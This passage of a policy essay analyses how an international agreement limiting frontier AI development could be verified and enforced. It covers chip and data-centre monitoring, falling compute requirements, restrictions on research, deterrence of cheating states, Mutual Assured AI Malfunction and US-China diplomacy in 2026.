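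But chips are widely used commercial goods, and there may be 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, or roughly $107,000 per facility. At the same cost per site, 30,000 data centres would need $3.2 billion a year and about 20 times as many inspectors. Governments could afford that, but each visit would bring foreign inspectors near business or military secrets. Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to recognise and serve one purpose, and biotechnology, which is used throughout ordinary industry.

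Chips also leave less evidence behind than uranium does. Inspectors can find radioactive uranium particles in a building long after the owner has emptied it. A room that once held AI chips may show signs of heavy power and cooling equipment, but nothing that proves what the chips computed.

The accounting that protects nuclear stocks doesn't work for software, because copying software leaves the original in place. A stocktaking would show that 25 kilograms of enriched uranium had been stolen, but not that a model's weights had been copied. The thief also skips the large industrial stage, when searchers have the best chance of finding a secret project.

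A covert AI project could spread useful work over many sites, such as 20 small data centres. Iraq and Iran also dispersed their nuclear programmes, but each still needed a plant to enrich uranium in quantity, and that plant was the easiest part to find.

The amount that inspectors have to look for is also much less stable for AI than for nuclear weapons. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon. Critics think the true figure is several times lower, but it depends on physics and doesn't fall every year. If the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling threefold a year, then after five years a hidden project would need about 1/240 as much. An AI regime would have to tighten its limits continually to remain as effective as it was at the start.

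Governments also had time to learn from mistakes in nuclear monitoring. They created the Additional Protocol more than 20 years after the original safeguards, and only because Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that states can strengthen quickly. Waiting for a near miss would be much worse with AI if the first successful violation could produce a superintelligence.

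### Programmes that nobody discovered

Any detection rate based on known cases is too high, because it leaves out programmes that were never discovered. If two more states had each run a secret programme for 15 years without being found out, there would have been five exposures in 81 years of hiding, and the annual rate would fall from 10 to about 6 per cent.

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme shows that a well-kept secret can almost go unrecorded. The country built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and announced this in 1993. Foreign governments had long suspected a weapons programme, but they learned what it had achieved because South Africa chose to tell them.

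The record also omits some successes of monitoring. A state that gave up the idea of a secret programme because it expected to be caught leaves little trace. Intelligence agencies may also have known about some programmes well before they said so publicly, as they did with Fordow, so detection may have been faster than the record suggests.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. States want nuclear weapons for deterrence and prestige, and both require other countries to know about the weapons. New governments also tend to reveal what their predecessors hid. Neither reason applies well to a secret superintelligence project. Its leaders would gain most by staying silent until the system was ready to use, and a project that succeeded within a few years might finish before any change of government could expose it.

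## Research on little hardware, and how long monitoring can last

Chip registers, satellite searches and power meters work better against large projects than small ones. They protect against dangerous AI only while building it takes thousands of specialised chips. Today's leading models do take that many, but the compute needed for a given capability has been falling for more than a decade. If it keeps falling, the chips that inspectors missed at the start will eventually be enough to build dangerous AI.

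### How fast the requirement falls

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million, on better chips, for a Llama model that did not outperform it. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures, but few dispute that its methods saved a lot of compute.

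Researchers express such savings as a multiplier. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10²³, the gain is tenfold. To estimate a yearly rate, they can track the smallest training run that achieves a chosen capability, or fit a statistical model to many AI systems. Ho and colleagues took the statistical approach with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which is the source of the usual figure of about threefold.

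Other estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure by tracking the smallest training runs that achieved each score on a general index of capability. All these estimates rest on limited data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks go out of date quickly.

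Some of the fall comes from better data, including text that stronger models have written. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Because someone has to train the original first, distillation mainly helps a project catch up with a capability that already exists. It would therefore probably help a covert project less under MIRI's halt, which is meant to begin before anyone has built a dangerous system. Under Plan A, the declared projects keep advancing, and a covert project might find ways to learn from their models. Distillation probably doesn't fully explain the high estimates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

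### How long a limit on chips would last

Suppose a dangerous project needs an amount of compute R when monitoring begins, a hidden project can supply H, and the requirement falls by a factor g each year. After t years the requirement is R ÷ gᵗ. The hidden project has enough when this equals H, which gives the lifetime of the regime:

t = ln(R ÷ H) ÷ ln(g)

For example, a dangerous project might need 2 million H100-equivalents while only 10,000 are hidden, a 200-fold gap. If 500,000 were hidden, the upper end of a MIRI team member's guess, the gap would be only fourfold.

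| Yearly fall in the requirement | Lifetime with a 200-fold gap | Lifetime with a 4-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13 years | 3.4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 4 months |

If the requirement falls threefold a year, finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips makes the regime last only 2.1 years longer. Slowing the fall to 1.5-fold a year makes it last 2.7 times as long, whatever the gap. With a 200-fold gap, a ten-year plan could work if the requirement fell by no more than 1.7-fold a year, but a thirty-year halt would need that rate to be no more than 1.19-fold. The halt MIRI wants could last for decades, so it needs restrictions on research as well as on chips.

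The formula leaves out the wear on hidden chips. If a fifth of them failed each year and nobody could replace them, the lifetime with a 200-fold gap would rise from 4.8 to about 6 years at a threefold fall, and from 13 to 29 years at a 1.5-fold fall. A bigger problem is that nobody knows the size of the gap, R. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that developers cannot tell what a system will be able to do before they train it, so governments might discover the limit only after someone had crossed it. The formula is therefore better for comparing policies than for predicting a date.

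A regime can respond by lowering its limits, but not for long. If the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s in one place had to fall threefold a year, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years, and inspectors would then be looking for individual machines.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This much-quoted figure does not belong in the formula, because it measures the cost of running a finished model, whereas R is the compute needed to create one. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when competition cuts profits. The cost of a newly achieved score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. For open-weight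 models (those whose weights anyone can download), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes about 1.3-fold a year to cheaper hardware and about threefold to better algorithms. Even the threefold figure concerns running costs, which a developer can lower by using more compute to train a smaller model.

### Can researchers make progress on a few chips?

A limit on chips might slow algorithmic progress too, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much they have needed so far for 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

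About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight or fewer H100s. From the same data, MIRI's team concludes that about two-thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s supply, and a similar share used less than 10²² FLOP. The draft agreement imposes no restrictions below these levels. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s running at half speed could now complete in under an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

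These figures understate the compute used, because the published papers leave out failed experiments, the earlier research each idea built on, and much of the later testing on larger models. The sample also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everything developers do after initial training. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to use less, so they may have used more than they needed. The compute used has been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, then leaving aside innovations that need almost no training, the median innovation in 2028 will use around 1,000 H100s, and a strict limit would block more innovations than it would now. Some of this growth, though, may be only because researchers use whatever compute they have.

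### Ideas that work only at large scale

A good result on a small model is not enough if the method fails on a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without well-known innovations. Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding other innovations from the literature. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year.

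Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. At the scale of the largest models in 2017, the advantage would have been about 77-fold. The sevenfold figure that Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer therefore applies at only one scale. If compute stopped growing, developers would no longer get these extra gains, and measured progress would slow even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate.

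Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used fairly small models to work out how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. They recommended too little data, and the error became clear only after a Google DeepMind study in 2022. Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models of two sizes and found that some methods that help large models made small ones worse. A hidden team with a few chips might therefore discard a method that would help a large model. But other methods helped at both sizes, and together they gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but cannot stop it.

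A covert project may not be limited to 1.5-fold progress. The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which 16 H100s at half speed can do in two minutes, so even a tiny covert project would work at a much larger scale. The experiments also did not test better data or post-training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) covers whatever changes developers made, and finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over its sample period. Past methods may also favour large scale because budgets were growing when researchers developed them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might develop methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

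A rate of about 1.5-fold a year seems possible under a regime that restricts research as well as chips. Without restrictions on research, threefold seems a safer assumption. Either estimate could be badly wrong if someone discovered a radically more efficient kind of AI. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that such sudden leaps, using far less compute than usual, have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring over five years, but less so over thirty.

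### Scattered chips and home computers

A covert project could also combine many sets of chips that are each too small to require reporting. Fifty sets of 16 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, not counting delays from communication between them. Companies and independent groups keep publishing ways to train with less communication. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, since large models need a lot of it. Internet providers could also look for the traffic patterns of a shared training run, although a competent violator might disguise them.

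Phones, laptops and games consoles are a much larger source of unmonitored compute. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that not even China's government could secretly enlist that many. Ordinary devices also have too little memory and too slow a connection to work well together. Even with dedicated AI chips, the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

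This argument depends on the hardware requirement staying constant. If it fell threefold a year, a model that now needs 5 to 10 per cent of the world's devices would need 0.2 to 0.4 per cent after three years. Plan A aims to hold algorithmic progress down, and treats an economic boom that multiplies the number of devices as the greater concern. If device production seemed likely to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, Plan A would cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI.

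Barnett thinks controlling compute will probably be infeasible once a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. That point looks fairly distant. If training such a model now took 100,000 H100s, and a consumer card had a tenth of an H100's power, the compute required would have to fall by a factor of a million. That would take about 13 years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, or about 34 years if it fell by a factor of 1.5.

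Consumer hardware is much better at running models than at training them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Limits on chips therefore offer little protection once a dangerous model's weights have spread.

### Watching the research itself

Algorithmic progress determines how long the regime lasts, so Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with a legal category of restricted research that covers the work driving this progress. The category would also cover research on better methods for training on scattered chips, because these methods make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers.

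MIRI's team also proposes placing auditors inside organisations that used to do frontier research. If OpenAI switched to only building products with existing models, a few American and Chinese auditors would work there with enough access to confirm this. American nuclear power stations provide a precedent, as each has at least two resident government inspectors.

Developers would have to show inspectors the code for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would check, probably with software, that the code used only methods on an approved list, which would start with all the major known methods. A covert team could still invent something new on a few chips, but it would have to test the idea at scale on its own hidden chips rather than in declared data centres.

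The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier progress. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A member of MIRI's team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present rate. In the formula, this would change a threefold yearly fall to a 1.4-fold one and extend a lifetime of 4.8 years to more than 14. The guess is not based on data, and other people would presumably learn to do the missing researchers' work.

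Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Georgy Flyorov noticed a sign of this in 1942, when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. But a ban on AI research would weaken this signal, because every frontier researcher would stop publishing at once. Inspectors would need to know what each of them was doing. Some researchers might move to a country that refused to cooperate. A state that keeps foreigners out of its military data centres would probably also keep them away from its classified research.

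### Objections to restricting research

MIRI's team admits that it has no precise definition of restricted research yet. Such research can be hard to tell apart from ordinary programming. A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list are faster ways of doing the same calculation, and programmers in many industries do similar work. A narrow definition would miss some of the research that shortens the time the regime can last, and a broad one could make criminals of people who only wanted their software to run faster. The approved list partly avoids this problem, because inspectors can check whether a method is on it without deciding what counts as progress towards superintelligence. But it does not help with work on small machines, where most of the innovations in Barnett's sample began.

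The other common objection is that states would be banning ideas. Supporters of restrictions reply that the United States already classifies knowledge about nuclear weapons and can order inventors to keep some patents secret. But those rules cover a few specialised subjects, while AI research is an open field with tens of thousands of participants. States could intrude less by regulating jobs, funding and large experiments and leaving conversation and publication alone. A good idea that someone had in their spare time could then spread freely, though.

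Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to publication. It would slow algorithmic progress but make companies publish the research behind their models, so that no company or government could get far ahead. In reply to a proposal for secrecy, one of its authors said that restricting speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI's risks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it in secret. Openness also helps covert projects, because any progress that does occur reaches them too. Plan A can tolerate this better than MIRI's halt can, since its declared projects would use the same methods with far more compute than covert ones.

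### When AI does the research

All of these ways of watching research depend on human researchers, who can talk, defect or attract attention by disappearing. AI systems could replace most of these researchers. A covert project would then need to recruit fewer experts, and inspectors would have fewer people to interview.

This is already happening in part. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, completed very demanding tasks on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. IFP describes an open-ended project on an AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent. Two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent.

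As of August 2026, IFP had found only limited evidence that using AI to automate AI research speeds up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. Even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028. A simple forecast by the research organisation METR is that AI will automate more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

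If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly fall in the requirement would become ninefold, and the regime's lifetime would halve. A covert project would probably gain less than a leading company, because it would have far fewer chips to run AI researchers and test their ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles to very fast progress: limited compute for experiments and the months needed to train each new model. It still concludes that fully automated research could plausibly produce dramatically better AI within months on a fixed supply of chips. Methods that work only at large scale would make this harder, and Epoch AI adds that even millions of AI researchers might struggle to divide up the work and combine their results.

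The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models, on the assumption that those models are not dangerous in themselves. This assumption weakens as models become better at research. Barnett argues that once a model can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, including on clusters of only a few chips. Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. MIRI's team therefore wants an agreement before AI can automate research, which may leave only a few years to reach one.

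## Why states would consent, and what happens when one cheats

Inspections work only where governments let inspectors in. A government has to prefer an agreement to having no limits, both when it signs and for years afterward, and it has to act when another member breaks the rules. Any of these conditions could fail even if every chip register and power meter worked perfectly.

### What a government would gain and lose

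One reason a state might accept checks is that it fears losing control of AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that loss of control came first on the list of problems that motivated Plan A, ahead of the concentration of power and a third world war. A government that shares this fear has a reason to sign even if it is ahead in AI development, because its own laboratories could lose control of what they build.

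A government may also sign because it expects to lose the race. Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China keep developing AI but declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them. Each would then have some warning of what the other was building, which is worth having if both expect any lead to be short. If a lead could become permanent, the country behind would still welcome the warning, but the country in front would have little reason to join.

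President Trump has taken the front-runner's view. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, he said the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind.

Checks also expose secrets. One data centre may serve commercial customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. Daley points out that inspectors checking only the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which sites do military work. They could keep the data, and a future AI system might extract much more from it than anyone can today.

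### Checks that reveal too much

States seldom agree to limit weapons, even those that are very expensive for all of them. A state could dispel fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse such access because the inspectors would also learn things useful to an attacker.

In one model of arms control, one state could arm and another monitors it. A deal must give the monitoring state enough transparency to be confident of noticing a violation. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by arming itself, than keep the deal. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. If they reveal a lot, any access sufficient to detect cheating may be too much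 for the inspected state to accept.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Iraq's belief that the United States, which was trying to organise the overthrow of Saddam Hussein, would use what the inspectors learned. The resulting doubt about Iraq's weapons contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

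On this theory, chip factories should be among the easier places to inspect. There are few of them, most belong to civilian companies, and a rival army would gain little from a count of wafers. States would find a search for small hidden clusters much harder to accept, because inspectors might have to visit many military and intelligence sites.

Daley thinks fear of spying can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He recommends designing each check so that the inspected state can see what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The network gateway by Cankaya and colleagues, which sends inspectors only hashes and lets the operator confirm this, is one attempt at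 this. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether the approach would work across a whole regime against a determined state. It also doesn't limit what ordinary spies learn.

### When cheating pays

A state that is thinking of cheating has to weigh the gain from success against the cost of failure. Let G be the gain if nobody detects the violation, L the loss if somebody does, and p the chance of detection. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − p) × G − p × L. It does not pay when this is negative, which means when:

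p > G ÷ (G + L)

If G is four times L, p must exceed 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent.

| Gain compared with loss | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | More than 20% |
| Equal | More than 50% |
| 4 times as large | More than 80% |
| 9 times as large | More than 90% |
| 99 times as large | More than 99% |

A leader who expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance belongs near the bottom of the table.

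Deterrence depends on the chance of discovery over the whole life of a project. Known secret weapons programmes came to light at a rate of roughly 10 per cent a year, or 27 per cent over three years. At that rate, the loss from being caught would have to be 2.7 times the gain from going undetected to deter a three-year project. The loss would have to be about 17 times the gain to deter a violation that took only a month at a site with a 50 per cent chance of discovery each year. This is another reason MIRI's halt needs much better monitoring than Plan A does.

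Other states also have to respond to the violations they detect. With G at four times L, if they responded to nine in ten, the chance of detection would have to exceed 89 per cent, instead of 80, to deter cheating. If they responded to fewer than eight in ten, even certain detection would not be enough.

The formula assumes that a violator loses the gain when it is caught. But a violator that has already trained the model and copied the weights keeps the gain despite the penalty, so a penalty a quarter as large as the gain would not deter it, however likely it was to be caught. Cankaya's condition for deterring a covert adversary makes the harsher assumption that the violator keeps the gain. Daley therefore wants checks during training, with a rapid procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

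Coe and Vaynman derive a fuller condition, which also takes account of how quickly a secret effort might succeed and what the violator would give up by losing the deal. Leaving out the cost of the attempt, cheating does not pay in their model when:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × T

Here λ is the chance that the effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the other side can use to reward compliance, and T is how much better off the violator would be after success than under punishment. Suppose T is five times S. If λ is 10 per cent, monitors must notice at least 44 per cent of unfinished efforts in each period. If λ is 20 per cent, they must notice all of them. Faster AI progress would therefore make an agreement harder to sustain even if monitoring did not get worse.

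Rewards for members raise S and make cheating less attractive, so a regime that provides chips, shared research and profitable uses of AI can tolerate weaker monitoring than one that only forbids things. This favours Plan A over a strict halt, although the halt would still let people use existing models.

### Would frightened leaders enforce the rules?

MIRI's team expects that leaders who understood the danger would enforce an agreement aggressively. In a post on covert projects, one member calls this "verification at gunpoint". If the existing checks left too much doubt, governments would spend billions of dollars on better ones and accept more intrusion. They would also seriously consider destroying a suspect's AI infrastructure.

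Fear of losing control of a new AI system makes a leader easier to deter from cheating. Suppose a leader values winning at 100 and expects a loss of 25 if caught. Deterrence then requires a detection chance above 80 per cent. If the leader also sees a 30 per cent risk of losing control of the system, and counts that as a loss of 100, the expected gain from success falls from 100 to 40 and the required chance of detection falls to about 62 per cent. At a 50 per cent risk, the leader would have no reason to cheat even without monitoring. If losing control seemed ten times as bad as winning seemed good, a risk of about 9 per cent would have the same effect.

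But these numbers hold only if the danger disappears when the leader holds back. A leader who believes that a rival is secretly building superintelligence faces the danger anyway, and may prefer to be the one who builds it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Strong fear of the danger can change this so that each side would hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same. Fear therefore makes monitoring more useful but doesn't replace it, because the two sides still need monitoring to give them that confidence.

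That confidence would be hardest to provide if both governments had a method efficient enough to use without being detected. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A points out that refusing to use such a method would take much more conviction than signing an agreement whose violations are visible.

Fear also does little to prevent small violations. Training a model slightly above an agreed cap produces a somewhat better system and hardly changes the risk of disaster. Each side therefore gains by exceeding the cap, wherever it is set, and a series of small violations could restart the race. No government is likely to bomb a data centre over a training run 20 per cent above the limit, so members need milder penalties that they would use. Daley suggests extra inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets.

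The record of past enforcement only partly supports MIRI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, finds that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and that it often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The weak response after the IAEA reached its conclusion about Syria's secret reactor fits this pattern. In 2003, however, a frightened American government used force against Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

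MIRI is probably right that leaders who feared extinction would respond more firmly to cheating than governments have to ordinary treaty violations. Such leaders would presumably also act on weaker evidence, so the false alarm rate of every detection method matters much more.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think states will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not they have a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using anything from hacking to missile strikes. States would discuss in advance what would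 provoke an attack, and build data centres in remote areas so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that today's projects are easy targets. Their data centres are so large and hot that developers could not easily move them underground, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. The clearest trigger for an attack would be fully automated AI research. They say that in most projections such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

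The scheme, like a treaty, requires governments to see how far their rivals have progressed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. A government might overlook a breakthrough and fail to act, or mistake a national cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project and attack without cause. Because each side would know that the other could make such a mistake, both would have a reason to strike first. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point also questions whether great powers would recognise that a rival was close to superintelligence.

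*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI projects would have to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals while remaining vulnerable enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. A company that improved its defences against thieves could therefore alarm a foreign government.

The threat may also be too weak. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who object that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it destroyed. In the deterrence condition, L would then be close to zero, so the chance of successful sabotage would have to be close to 100 per cent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* expresses doubt that sabotage could reliably stop progress.

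Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that red lines can be somewhat vague, as they are for cyberattacks on power grids, and that sabotage is useful even if it only delays a project. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections and enforceable agreements. These are fair points about large, visible projects, but no state can sabotage a data centre that it has not found. MAIM could therefore be used to enforce an agreement, but it is a poor substitute for monitoring whether states comply.

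### Countries and criminals outside the agreement

A coalition would also have to deal with countries that never signed. MIRI's team imagines the coalition warning these countries that if they refuse monitoring, it will do almost anything to stop them from building superintelligence, even if they treat its actions as grounds for war. This threat would probably be credible against a small country with a few data centres full of foreign chips, where cutting off supplies might be enough, but much less credible against a state with nuclear weapons.

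Such a state might also feel threatened by everyone else's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave this danger in place, and could increase it if other nuclear powers expected the two to share the results. Daley adds that a working regime would need help from the other countries that host relevant chips and cloud services.

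One reader asked MIRI how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from starting its own AI project. Cartels have plenty of money and an interest in unusual weapons, and the reader expected them to pick up unwanted chips and recruit researchers who rejected the ban. A MIRI team member replied that few chips would go unwanted, and that governments would obstruct recruitment as they do with terrorist groups.

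Threatening cartels with punishment would do little more to deter them, because governments are already trying to catch their leaders. Governments would have to deny them chips and experts instead. As long as dangerous AI takes thousands of chips, that seems feasible, and cheating by a state looks like the larger risk.

### When an agreement ends

States also leave agreements openly, or let them expire. New START, a 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2021. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that the two governments extended it for five years without conditions. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures. The extension ran out in February 2026. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three treaties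 that states had already abandoned, covering intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

Monitoring under New START broke down about three years before the treaty's limits expired. If an AI agreement failed in the same order, everyone would at least know when the inspectors left that the limits might not last. That warning would be useful only if the remaining members could respond before the state leaving the agreement finished a dangerous system.

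An agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years, about as long as Plan A's delay, but only a 21 per cent chance of surviving thirty. A halt lasting decades needs either unusually stable politics or members who would quickly negotiate a replacement.

A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion reads Plan A as expecting its treaty to collapse eventually, with the main benefit being the alignment research done before then. On that reading, a temporary agreement can be worthwhile. But once the treaty collapsed, governments that no longer trusted each other would have to carry out Kokotajlo's proposal to destroy the newly built data centres.

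Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

### Politics in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

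IFP points out that "pacing" could mean many policies. It proposes that governments identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once research crossed a threshold, governments would encourage companies to move staff and compute into safety work or new applications. This would be much less restrictive than Plan A or MIRI's halt, and IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

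The companies face the same problem as states. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. It also describes a financial obstacle, with roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI.

Domestic rules may have to come before an international deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before a deal with China. He now thinks Washington would be more likely to get a deal if it had already introduced a good version of the rules at home. The US government has shown it can hold back individual models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

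IFP wants Congress to require more transparency about automated AI research, and to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The centre would help lead a consortium that develops verification technology and builds a fully verifiable data centre. IFP worries that, without such preparation, public alarm could lead to cruder laws, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. It also asks Congress to tighten chip controls and extend the American lead. A longer lead would give the United States more time and bargaining power but, if Daley's argument is right, less reason to accept limits.

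Talks between the United States and China have so far produced modest results. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Before they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

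None of these steps limits AI development or lets inspectors into a data centre. IFP recommends using the talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement, which would be a more direct step towards a monitoring regime. Meanwhile, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are likely to discuss import duties and the tariff truce.

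## How a small, secret rival would fare

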